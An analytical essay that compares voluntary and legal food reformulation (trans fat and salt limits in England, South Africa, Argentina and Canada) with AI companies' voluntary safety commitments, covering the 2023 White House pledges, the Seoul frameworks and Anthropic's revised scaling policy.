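It is still unclear which businesses would have to report. Retail Times says the five want the law to cover all food and drink businesses, while FoodBev Media says they want it to cover large ones. The Federation wants it to include restaurants and takeaways, which compete with its members. The case for including them is good, because they barely cut sugar under the voluntary programme. Leaving them out could also repeat the American mistake of recording an improvement in packaged food when people had simply gone out to eat.

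## Countries that replaced voluntary limits with law

Some governments stopped asking food companies to change their recipes and required them to by law. Denmark limited industrial trans fat in 2003, and South Africa and Argentina both passed limits on salt in 2013. A law has an advantage over a pledge because it applies to companies that would never have signed one. Instant noodles and bread became less salty under South Africa's law, but the government set up no system for checking compliance, and it loosened several of the limits. The largest study of salt intake in South Africa found that intake fell about as much as it did in Britain during the early years of Britain's voluntary targets.

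### Who signed England's trans fat pledge

Trans fat was an early success for voluntary reformulation in Britain, where manufacturers removed most of it with encouragement from the Food Standards Agency. By 2007, a sample of processed foods that included pizza, breakfast cereals and savoury snacks contained less than 0.2 g per 100 g, according to Knai, James and colleagues (2017), in *An evaluation of a public–private partnership to reduce artificial trans fatty acids*. Much of what remained was in fast food and takeaways. Some kebab meals contained as much as 5.2 g, and someone who ate a lot of this food could still take in 20 g a day.

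The Responsibility Deal's trans fat pledge let a company either declare that it did not use artificial trans fat or promise to remove it within 12 months. Ninety organisations made the declaration, and the evaluators judged that 82 of them had already removed their trans fat, or started to, before the Deal began. This was almost inevitable, because a company could truthfully make the declaration only after it had stopped using trans fat. Once it had confirmed that it had stopped, it had nothing further to report.

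Only 11 organisations promised to remove trans fat: five caterers, two universities, two pub chains, an entertainment company and a small specialised manufacturer. The evaluators thought the Deal had probably prompted three of the 11 to act and might have prompted another five. Large manufacturers and fast-food producers belonged to the Deal, but none signed this part of the pledge.

Knai and colleagues conclude that the pledge contributed a negligible amount. They relied on each company's own paperwork to judge what had prompted it, but the list of signatories is damning even without those judgements. The pledge attracted companies that had already dealt with the problem rather than those that still needed to. An AI safety agreement could fail in the same way if careful developers signed it for the publicity and the most reckless ones stayed out.

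### Bans on trans fat

Denmark's trans fat ban covered both imported and domestic food, so foreign manufacturers could not undercut Danish ones with cheaper oils. Austria and Switzerland introduced similar bans in 2009. In England, a ban would have applied to every takeaway and small shop, but someone would still have had to inspect them.

Some large companies also wanted a law. In October 2015, Kellogg, Mars, Mondelēz and Nestlé joined health and consumer groups in asking the European Commission to consider a legal limit of 2 g of industrial trans fat per 100 g of fat. A company that has already changed its oils loses little from such a law.

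Knai and colleagues also summarise two systematic reviews of trans fat policies. Downs et al. (2013) covered 26 studies that measured trans fat in food, diets, blood or breast milk after a real policy change. They found that all the policies had some merit, but national and local bans worked best, while voluntary limits and compulsory labels had variable results. Hendry et al. (2015) found considerable reductions in all seven studies of legal limits and in six of seven studies of compulsory labels. They looked only at regulation, so their review can't show that regulation did better than voluntary action. The claim that a ban would be the most effective and fairest policy for England comes from a modelling study.

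Trans fat is also about the easiest case for a ban. It has no nutritional value, and manufacturers can replace it with other fats, so a government can aim for almost none. It can't do that with salt, so it has to choose a level for each food, and companies have a reason to argue about every level.

### Why South Africa chose a law

South Africa limited salt by law without first trying a voluntary agreement. Kaldor, Thow and Schönfeldt (2018), in *Using regulation to limit salt intake and prevent non-communicable diseases*, interviewed ten people from government, universities, charities and the food industry about the decision. Officials had considered self-regulation, but they and others thought a law would be faster and more effective. The country had many small and medium-sized food companies, which seemed unlikely to follow voluntary standards. Some interviewees also suspected that companies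 would make only minimal cuts without a law.

The food companies initially asked for regulation because they wanted the same rules for everyone. They became less keen when they saw how strict the draft limits were and how soon they would apply. One industry interviewee complained, "One moment we're still brainstorming and the next moment, there's a regulation!" Officials replied that the industry had already had years to act. The government moved the second deadline from 2018 in the draft to 2019 in the final version.

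Like the British manufacturers who requested compulsory reporting, they wanted a particular law. The interviews took place in 2015, before the limits applied, and the three industry interviewees came from large companies and trade bodies. No small producers were interviewed, although their expected reluctance was one reason for the law.

### What the limits changed

South Africa's Department of Health set two sodium limits for each of 13 kinds of food in its *Regulations Relating to the Reduction of Sodium in Certain Foodstuffs* (2013). The first applied from 30 June 2016 and the second, stricter one from 30 June 2019. The table shows the limits as the department later amended them, with a date in brackets where a limit took effect later than these dates. The last column shows the sodium in the median product after the final limits took effect, from *Determining food industry compliance to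 mandatory sodium limits* (van der Westhuizen, Frank and colleagues, 2023). All figures are in milligrams of sodium per 100 g, and 400 mg of sodium is about 1 g of salt.

| Food | First limit | Final limit | Median product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 400 | 380 | 357 |
| Breakfast cereals and porridges | 500 | 400 | 138 |
| Fat and butter spreads | 550 | 450 | 450 |
| Savoury snacks | 800 | 700 | 608 |
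| Flavoured potato crisps | 650 | 550 | 517 |
| Salted and salt-and-vinegar snacks | 1,000 | 850 | 650 |
| Cured processed meat | 1,300 (March 2017) | 1,150 (April 2020) | 988 |
| Uncured processed meat | 850 | 650 (April 2020) | 860 |
| Raw sausages | 800 (April 2020) | 600 (April 2020) | 838 |
| Soup powders | 5,500 | 3,500 | 3,491 |
| Gravy and sauce powders | 3,500 | 2,000 | 3,591 |
| Instant noodles with flavouring | 1,500 | 800 | 683 |
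| Stock cubes and similar | 18,000 | 15,000 | 12,355 |

Van der Westhuizen's team photographed the labels of packaged foods in six supermarket chains in Cape Town. More than 70% of products met the final limit in nine of the 13 categories, but no category had full compliance.

Instant noodles provide good evidence that the law changed recipes. The median product contained 1,201 mg when the limit was 1,500 mg, and 683 mg after the limit dropped to 800 mg. Soup powders were even closer to their limit, with a median of 5,364 mg under the first limit of 5,500 mg and 3,491 mg under the final limit of 3,500 mg. British soft drinks also clustered just below the levy's threshold.

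Gravy powders did worst, with only one of 35 products meeting the final limit. However, the paper gives the same mean and maximum for gravy powders as for soup powders, so some of the figures for one of them may be wrong. Only six of 26 uncured meats complied. The sausage figure comes from three products, too few to support a conclusion.

*The Sodium Content of Processed Foods in South Africa* (Peters, Dunford and colleagues, 2017) cites a modelling study that informed the law, which estimated that the law could prevent 7,400 cardiovascular deaths, 6,400 of them through bread alone. The paper's own survey of labels, from June 2015 to August 2016, found that only 27% of breads met the first limit around the time it took effect. In the later survey, more than 70% met the stricter final limit. The two teams sampled different shops, but that is a large change for a staple food. The final limit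 is equivalent to 0.95 g of salt, slightly below the maximum of 1.01 g in Britain's voluntary targets for 2024.

Other limits required much less. Peters and colleagues found that 67% of the 1,851 products the law covered already met the first limits. The median breakfast cereal contained 171 mg of sodium, about a third of what the law allowed, so high compliance among cereals is almost no evidence of the law's effect. For other foods, the 67% is harder to interpret because companies had known the limits since 2013, and some had probably changed their recipes before the deadline, as drinks companies did before the British levy.

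### Looser limits and missing foods

The government changed the limits in 2017 and 2019, mostly for meat. Under the original rules, cured meat could contain 950 mg of sodium from 2016 and 850 mg from 2019. The amended rules allowed 1,300 mg and then 1,150 mg, and both took effect later than the limits they replaced. In Peters and colleagues' survey, the median cured product contained 864 mg, so more than half already met the original first limit when the government raised it. The government also redrew the meat categories, which makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable, but the new limits clearly required less of most manufacturers.

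The final limit for gravy powders rose from 1,500 mg to 2,000 mg, and the one for stock cubes from 13,000 mg to 15,000 mg. Raw sausages had two limits that both started on 30 April 2020, so the looser one never had any effect. Governments can therefore weaken laws as well as voluntary targets, but they have to publish the new limits, which makes the concessions easier to see than they were with the British calorie pledge.

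The law also left out some very salty foods, including soy sauce and biltong, a dried meat with a median of 2,079 mg of sodium per 100 g. The government's reason was that these foods contribute little to total salt intake, which is sensible if people don't switch to them. The 2017 amendment exempted some traditionally cured meats too. Recipe limits don't affect the salt people add themselves, which makes up about 40% of intake in South Africa, according to Kaldor and colleagues.

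### A law that nobody enforced

The national health department wrote the limits but left enforcement to municipal health officers, who had many other laws to enforce. An officer can report a loaf that exceeds the salt limit in one shop, but the company that baked it may sell the same bread across the country. The maximum fine is R20,000 (about $1,245) for a first offence and R80,000 (about $4,900) for a third. A court can also impose a prison sentence, but van der Westhuizen and colleagues knew of no case in which any penalty had been imposed under the salt rules.

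The South African government didn't monitor compliance nationally, so university researchers did. In November 2021, more than five years after the first limits took effect, 26 people met mainly to set up a way to monitor compliance, according to the Heart and Stroke Foundation South Africa's *Report of the 2nd Expert Stakeholders Group* (2022). Industry interviewees had predicted in 2015 that weak enforcement would in effect leave companies to regulate themselves. They expected large companies to comply and small ones to ignore the rules.

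The compliance figures can't test that prediction well, because the survey covered only large supermarket chains, and compliance in small shops could be much lower. The survey also relied on the sodium content listed on manufacturers' labels, and another South African study found that laboratory results differed from the labels.

Still, many large companies changed their products without a realistic prospect of a serious fine. They may have complied out of habit, for fear of bad publicity, or because supermarkets would not stock illegal food. The studies don't distinguish between these explanations. If large AI companies behave similarly, a law could change what they do even before a regulator is ready to enforce it. But a company that skipped a safety test would be much harder to catch than one that used too much salt, because salt content is printed on the packet.

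### Whether South Africans ate less salt

The largest study of intake followed 5,059 adults aged 40 and over in a rural part of the country. The American College of Cardiology's *Sodium Reduction and Salt Substitutes Shown to Decrease BP, Recurrent Stroke* (2025) summarises its results. Thomas Gaziano and colleagues collected single urine samples in three rounds between 2014 and 2022 to estimate daily sodium intake. Estimated intake fell by 0.22 g between the first and second rounds. By the third round it was 0.23 g below the first, a fall of about 10%, equivalent to just under 0.6 g of salt.

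Nearly all of the fall had therefore happened by the second round. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Legislation reducing salt content in processed foods* dates that round to 2018, a year before most of the stricter limits applied. Those limits seem to have had almost no effect on this group, even though they coincided with big cuts to the salt in noodles and soup powders. Perhaps these people ate little of either, or added salt to compensate.

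Each one-gram reduction in sodium was associated with a 1.3-point drop in the upper blood pressure reading, so the average reduction would correspond to a drop of about 0.3 points. The share of people eating less than 2 g of sodium a day rose from 7% to 17%. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't prove the law caused the changes.

A national study cited by Van der Westhuizen and colleagues appears to show a larger effect, a fall of 1.16 g of salt a day between 2015 and 2018–19. It used 24-hour urine collections, which are more reliable than single samples. But the fall appeared only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the people in the two rounds, so it depends heavily on whether they adjusted correctly. The medians hardly moved, going from 7.8 g to 7.7 g among adults under 50 and from 5.8 g to 6.0 g among older adults. The 7.7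 g figure came from only 92 people.

Another team used 24-hour collections from 311 young adults before and after the limits began. The participants' median intake fell from 7.9 g to 7.3 g, a change close to Gaziano's figure.

*Using food composition tables to estimate decreases in sodium intake* applied old and new figures for the sodium in foods to the same reported diets in one Western Cape township. The new recipes lowered estimated intake by 94 mg of sodium a day, or a little over 0.2 g of salt. This figure is calculated, not measured, and assumes that nobody ate differently. But if it is roughly right for the rest of the country, reformulation explains less than half of the fall in Gaziano's study, and something else was also reducing salt intake.

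Average salt intake in Britain also fell by about 0.6 g a day in the early years of its voluntary targets, when companies faced the threat of a law. The methods and populations differ too much for a precise comparison, but the South African studies give little reason to think that a law cuts salt intake more than a well-run voluntary programme does.

In *Dietary Sodium- and Potassium-Enriched Salt Substitutes*, an editorial published alongside Gaziano's study, Jones, Egan and Lackland (2025) argue that the study supports moving beyond voluntary efforts, and they ask the US Food and Drug Administration to consider compulsory limits. The study supports the view that salt limits can help, but it doesn't compare a law with a voluntary programme, so it can't show that compulsion made the difference.

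### How Argentina's agreements became law

Argentina started with a voluntary programme. From 2009, it sought to cut the sodium in bread by 25% across 9,000 bakeries and made agreements with 58 companies on 793 products, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2024). Sodium reductions in those products ranged from 4% to 32%.

Argentina's Congress passed *Ley 26.905* (2013), which sets maximum sodium levels in an annex, on 13 November 2013. Companies had 12 months to comply after the law came into force, and small and medium-sized ones had 18, according to La Voz's *Es ley la reducción del consumo de sodio*. Sebastián Laspiur, a health ministry official, said that the voluntary agreements had been very successful and that the law made them compulsory. He also said the law would help take salt shakers off tables, according to EnSegundos' *En Argentina por ley los alimentos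 bajarán 15% la sal* (2013).

Because Argentina's law grew out of voluntary agreements, about 85% of products already complied when it took effect. The annex that Argentina's Chamber of Deputies passed allowed 950 mg of sodium per 100 g in fresh chorizo, while South Africa's final limit for raw sausages is 600 mg. Laws like Argentina's mainly extend the limits to companies that stayed out of the agreements and stop the others from reversing their cuts.

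Argentina was also slow to build on its law. The government did not issue the decree implementing it until 2017. In 2023, it lowered the limits for snacks by 5% and for snack biscuits by 10%, according to Alimentos Argentinos' *Monitor Límites Máximos Snacks y Snacks Galleta*. By comparison, the British Food Standards Agency had planned to tighten its voluntary targets every two years. According to the same Argentine publication, salt intake is 11 g a day, more than double the recommended level. That figure may be old, and a single figure can't show whether intake rose or fell after the law.

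### Canada's targets and the case for compulsion

Canada set voluntary sodium targets for 2012 to 2016. Van der Westhuizen and colleagues, citing the government's evaluation, report that 14% of products met their targets and 48% had no meaningful reduction in sodium. These figures may refer to product categories rather than individual products, because they add that sodium rose in six of the categories that made no progress.

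They conclude from this, and from Britain's mixed results in 2017 and 2018, that South Africa's law worked better than voluntary targets. Their compliance figures don't support such a firm conclusion. Britain's 52% is the share of category averages that met a target, while South Africa's figures count individual products below a maximum. A country can also raise its compliance rate by choosing easier limits, as South Africa did for cured meat. Canada's poor result is good evidence that targets alone may achieve little, but showing how much a legal penalty adds would require comparing equally strict limits.

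For *Policy interventions to address major public health challenges*, Winpenny, Exley and colleagues interviewed people in government, industry, universities and charities about salt and alcohol labelling policies in Australia, Denmark, Finland and France. The interviewees said voluntary agreements were quicker to introduce but often achieved less than they would expect from regulation. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they fit the evidence on trans fat better than the evidence on salt. The interviewees also thought that the threat of regulation gave companies a reason to take part, and that companies would volunteer only when it cost them little.

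## The 2023 White House AI commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Nine more companies joined over the following year. As with the early British salt targets, the government said binding rules would follow. But it set no numerical targets or deadlines, and it assigned nobody to check what the companies did.

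University researchers Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani later looked for public evidence that the companies had kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* reports that they found it for about half of what the companies had promised.

### What the companies promised

The original wording is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In plain terms, the companies promised to:

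1. test major new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, using their own staff and outside experts (this is called red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from disloyal employees;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them;
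6. publish reports on what their models can and can't do, including the results of safety tests;
7. do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. help use AI against major problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of these promises requires a company to hold back a dangerous model. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explained how test results would affect the decision to release a model, or how they would decide whether to publish its weights. Under the commitments as written, a company could find that its model helped people make biological weapons, report this, and release the model anyway without breaking its promises on testing and reporting.

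Some of the promises are also so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has broken them. Under the seventh, companies "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy. The Federal Trade Commission can act on broken promises, but it would struggle to prove that a company had failed to advance privacy.

### Three waves of signatories

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September. That day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Apple signed in July 2024. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, told Tech Brew (2024) that Apple's signing was "a natural outgrowth"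 of the AI products it had launched in June.

The scope widened between the first two waves. In July, the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could have released a major new model without testing it, as long as the model was no more powerful than GPT-4. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any model more powerful than the company's own best. Under the old scope, the new signatories would have committed to very little, because few of them were likely to build the most powerful model in the world.

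The September version covers more models but commits companies to less for each one. Companies had to test for biological or hacking risks only "where relevant to the model’s capabilities and use case", and presumably they would decide what was relevant themselves. It is unclear whether the first seven companies also adopted this wording. Neither version covers a new model that is slightly weaker overall than the company's best, even if it is better at something dangerous.

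### How the researchers scored 16 companies

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the White House text. The promise to protect weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it has a programme to detect threats from insiders, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

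Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the team attributes much of it to the vague wording of the commitments. Differences of one or two indicators between companies therefore mean little.

| Company | Signed | Indicators met (of 30) | Score |
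|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 20 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 15 | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 | 50% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 14 | 47% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43% |
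| Scale AI | September 2023 | 12 | 40% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 11 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13% |

The average was 53%, although the published version's abstract rounds it to 54%. The table uses the study's detailed scores, but the study's main text gives lower figures for Palantir and Scale AI, 37% each.

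Some companies got points for commitments that didn't apply to them. Eight of the 16 had no models that produced sound or images but received full credit for the commitment to mark such content. Palantir also received full credit for protecting model weights because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not build frontier models. Half of its 14 points came from these two commitments. Without any points of this kind, the 16 companies would average about 50%.

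The scoring of the fourth commitment understated how many companies had met it. Companies could either set up a new reward scheme or add AI to an existing one, but the researchers scored these as two separate indicators, so five companies that had done only one got half marks. The average score was 34%, although by the researchers' own evidence eight of the 16 companies had met the commitment.

### What a zero means

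Apple met four of the 30 indicators (13%). It belonged to a government-run consortium on AI safety, reported what its models could do, published safety research, and worked on privacy. Every other company also met the first two of these four.

Apple's other 26 scores were zeros. A zero means that the researchers did not find good enough public evidence that a company had kept that part of its commitments, so the zeros don't show that Apple broke 26 promises. In some cases, such as protection against insider threats, they found nothing. In others, Apple had published something that fell short of their criteria. It had described red-teaming its models but not which risks the tests covered, so it got no point for internal testing. It had also said it would label AI-generated images, but had not shown that it was doing so.

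Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, and some of the commitments may not have covered its flagship model. Both versions of the commitments apply only to models more powerful than those that already existed, and Apple had launched its AI products before it signed.

The researchers were not always equally strict. OpenAI did not get the point for reporting limitations because its report on o1 described many safety problems but did not cover the model's limitations comprehensively. Google got the point for a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere got it for listing the languages its model supports.

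### Security and secrecy

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The study's abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. Those figures count Palantir as a zero, but the detailed scores give it full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies on zero. Without Palantir, the average is 18%. Of the other companies, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best, with two out of three points each.

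Wang and colleagues accept that companies have a legitimate reason to say little about security, because a detailed account of their defences would help thieves. A company could therefore protect its weights extremely well and still score zero. Meta's zero is also hard to interpret, because the company lets anyone download the weights of some of its most advanced models and the commitment covers only unreleased weights.

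But the need for secrecy doesn't justify disclosing nothing. Anthropic got its point for insider threats because its safety policy indicated that it had a programme to deal with them. A thief would learn almost nothing from that, and other companies could have disclosed as much. The researchers similarly argue that because at least one company met each security indicator, the others could probably publish more without much risk.

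Such a brief statement is also weak evidence that the programme works. An independent inspector would need to examine a company's security in confidence to find out how well it protects its model weights, and the White House did not arrange this.

A zero for reward schemes is more informative, because they work only if outsiders know about them. If the researchers searched the company's website and couldn't find a scheme, a hacker who had discovered a flaw might not find one either.

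### Whether the commitments changed anything

The study measures compliance and provides very little evidence about additionality. It has no baseline from before July 2023, so it can't show which practices began after the companies signed. The researchers also used an AI search tool to look for further evidence, asking it what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed. Salesforce got its point for protecting children based on a 2019 document.

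Other points probably reflect what companies would have done anyway, as most of the trans fat declarations in England probably did. For example, all 16 companies described what their models could do, and Wang and colleagues note that companies have a commercial reason to do this.

Some of the practices were new. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to new models before release. The institute did not exist when they signed the commitments. But by the time of that agreement, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI, and both companies had made further promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so the new practices can't be credited to the 2023 commitments alone.

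The Frontier Model Forum is a similar case. Ee and O'Brien note that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it five days after the White House announcement. The companies almost certainly started planning it before the announcement, but they may have done so because they knew what they were about to promise.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by dating each practice, as the London team tried to do with companies' plans under the Responsibility Deal. Many of the documents for which companies received points are dated. This would separate practices that began before the commitments from those that began after, though it would not establish what companies would have done without the commitments.

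### Why early signatories scored higher

The seven companies in the first wave averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the second. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The two comparisons are almost the same, because the Forum's members were all the first-wave companies except Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, which suggests that signing early was not what mattered, though it is only one company.

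Membership directly earned companies points on two indicators about sharing information. Without those indicators, the gap between members and non-members falls only from 34 percentage points to about 30, so the points awarded for membership explain little of the gap.

It is more likely that the commitments suited these companies better. These companies include the largest AI developers, which can afford staff to run tests and write reports, and the White House wrote the first version with them in mind. Palantir and Salesforce mostly sell software to other organisations, so a promise to test frontier models is less relevant to their business. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum only in May 2024, so membership is unlikely to have caused much of what the researchers found by the end of that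 year.

### The researchers' recommendations

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, with a specific goal and a statement of what evidence would show that a company had met it. The Responsibility Deal's alcohol pledge supports this, but the American calorie pledge shows that precision alone is not enough.

They also want commitments that fit each company or its role in the industry. The White House did some of this in 2024, when it negotiated separate commitments on sexual images and gave Meta and Microsoft different duties. Tailored commitments would avoid awarding Palantir points for protecting weights it does not have. But a company that negotiates its own terms has more opportunity to ask for easy ones.

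Their last recommendation is that the public should be able to verify what companies have done. They suggest, for example, that each company publish a report six months after signing, explaining what it did for each commitment and which of those actions it would not otherwise have taken. Judging by the Responsibility Deal's yearly reports, a common format and an outside check would matter more than the duty to report. Companies also judge their own conduct generously. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models met the commitment on sharing information, but the researchers gave credit only for information that went beyond public disclosure.

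### After the change of administration

The commitments were supposed to lead to binding rules. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) described Biden's executive order as building on them. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, but according to Wang and colleagues, nobody undid the companies' commitments. The official texts are still available on an archived website.

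The study's scores therefore describe what companies had disclosed while the government that obtained the commitments was still in office and promising regulation. They can't show whether companies did less once regulation became less likely, as Britain's food companies may have done after 2011.

Some evidence suggests that the commitments became less prominent. In March 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that Anthropic had removed them from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company still intended to honour them. Wang and colleagues had praised Anthropic for a web page that matched its actions to its promises, including those made to the White House. By July 2026, the page's sections on risk assessment, cybersecurity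 and public reporting referred to promises made to the G7 and in Seoul, but not to the 2023 commitments.

A company can remove a promise from a web page and still keep the practice. The same page describes outside testing, rewards for reporting weaknesses and published safety results, all of which the 2023 commitments asked for. But it is harder to hold a company to a promise after the company has removed it.

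It is also unclear whether the commitments still apply. The companies intended them to last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", but did not say who would decide when that had happened. Anthropic now has a separate framework for complying with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, which covers some of the same issues. The White House obtained a new commitment in September 2026, but no one appears to have formally ended the old ones.

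## AI company safety frameworks since the 2024 Seoul summit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They could have to give up much more under this agreement than under the White House commitments of the year before, which had not required companies to hold back a dangerous model.

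Anthropic had already made a similar promise on its own in September 2023, when it said it would pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped the unconditional version of that promise in February 2026, before its models had reached the levels at which it expected the promise to become hard to keep.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May. The signatories came from more countries than those of the White House commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Mistral from Europe, G42 from the Middle East, and Samsung and Zhipu.ai from Asia, alongside American companies such as Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

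Each company agreed to publish a *safety framework* by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to Longterm Wiki, the framework had to define explicit thresholds for intolerable risk. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the model's risks below its threshold.

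The Seoul commitments covered the AI models themselves and set a deadline for publishing safety frameworks, but each company chose its own risk thresholds. A salt agreement on the same terms would have let each baker set its own salt limit and promise not to exceed it.

### Who published, and when

Three of the 16 companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had a framework before the Seoul summit. Anthropic points out that the other two adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its own. All three had already done most of what they promised in Seoul.

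The deadline does seem to have prompted other companies to publish. Wildeford reported from Paris, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had just released frameworks, so at least eight of the 16 companies had one by the end of the summit. Drinks companies similarly changed many of their recipes in the months around the start of the British levy. The AI commitments probably prompted more new action than England's trans fat pledge, which mostly attracted companies that had nothing left to do, although writing a policy is far easier than obeying one.

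By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, so at least four of the signatories still had none. Later counts would be a poorer measure of voluntary compliance, because California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks by law.

Publication dates can also make a company's record look better than it is. xAI released a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but missed that deadline. In July, it launched Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report. It published the revised framework in August.

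Google had its framework ready on time but was late with a safety report on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made the model available to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a first safety report, and described the early release as experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The Seoul text set a date for frameworks but not for reports on individual models, so both positions were arguable. A safety report published after a model's release can't help outsiders judge beforehand whether the company should release it.

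### What graders found in the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria were drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and they cover identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored only 52%.

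Most companies had not put a number on the risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. An outsider would need both to catch a company breaking the Seoul promise. Low scores on other criteria are less surprising, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop methods that older industries built up over decades. The study also graded documents rather than conduct, so its scores don't show whether a company follows its framework or how careful it is in practice.

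*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates six ways of governing AI on a four-point scale from strong to failing, using questions from political theory such as whether outsiders can impose consequences for poor conduct. One person assigned all the ratings, whereas the White House study used two scorers for every indicator, and they still disagreed a lot. In the paper's assessment, voluntary commitments are the weakest design of the six, but they also govern some of the AI systems that outsiders find hardest to evaluate. The paper therefore can't establish whether the problems come from the design or from the systems. A better-written agreement could fix a weak design, but it would do much less about models that outsiders don't know how to assess.

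### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally used "if-then" rules. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to move to a stricter set of safeguards, or "AI Safety Level". The 2023 version, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, similarly describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time.

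Anthropic revised the policy several times without removing that commitment. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, it narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it lowered the requirement in the same month that it first had to put the new safeguards into effect.

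Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten on 24 February, went much further. It separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding safeguards are on the industry list, and Anthropic now writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company's remaining promises depend on its competitors and concern "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

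| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make a strong argument that theirs are safe | To match their overall safety, and delay until it does |
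| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A promise to pause would matter most in that situation, and Anthropic no longer makes one. In an April update, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it would be free to do so without any policy.

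### Anthropic's reasons

The company's main argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. A baker who cuts salt alone has the same problem, although competitors do not usually endanger that baker's customers.

This argument was equally strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company had hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies and that governments would step in before the most expensive safeguards were required. Competitors did adopt policies, but Anthropic judged that the political climate had turned against regulation. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" as well as the lack of effective rules. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to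 face a situation in which a pause would let careless rivals take over, though it acknowledged in the new policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

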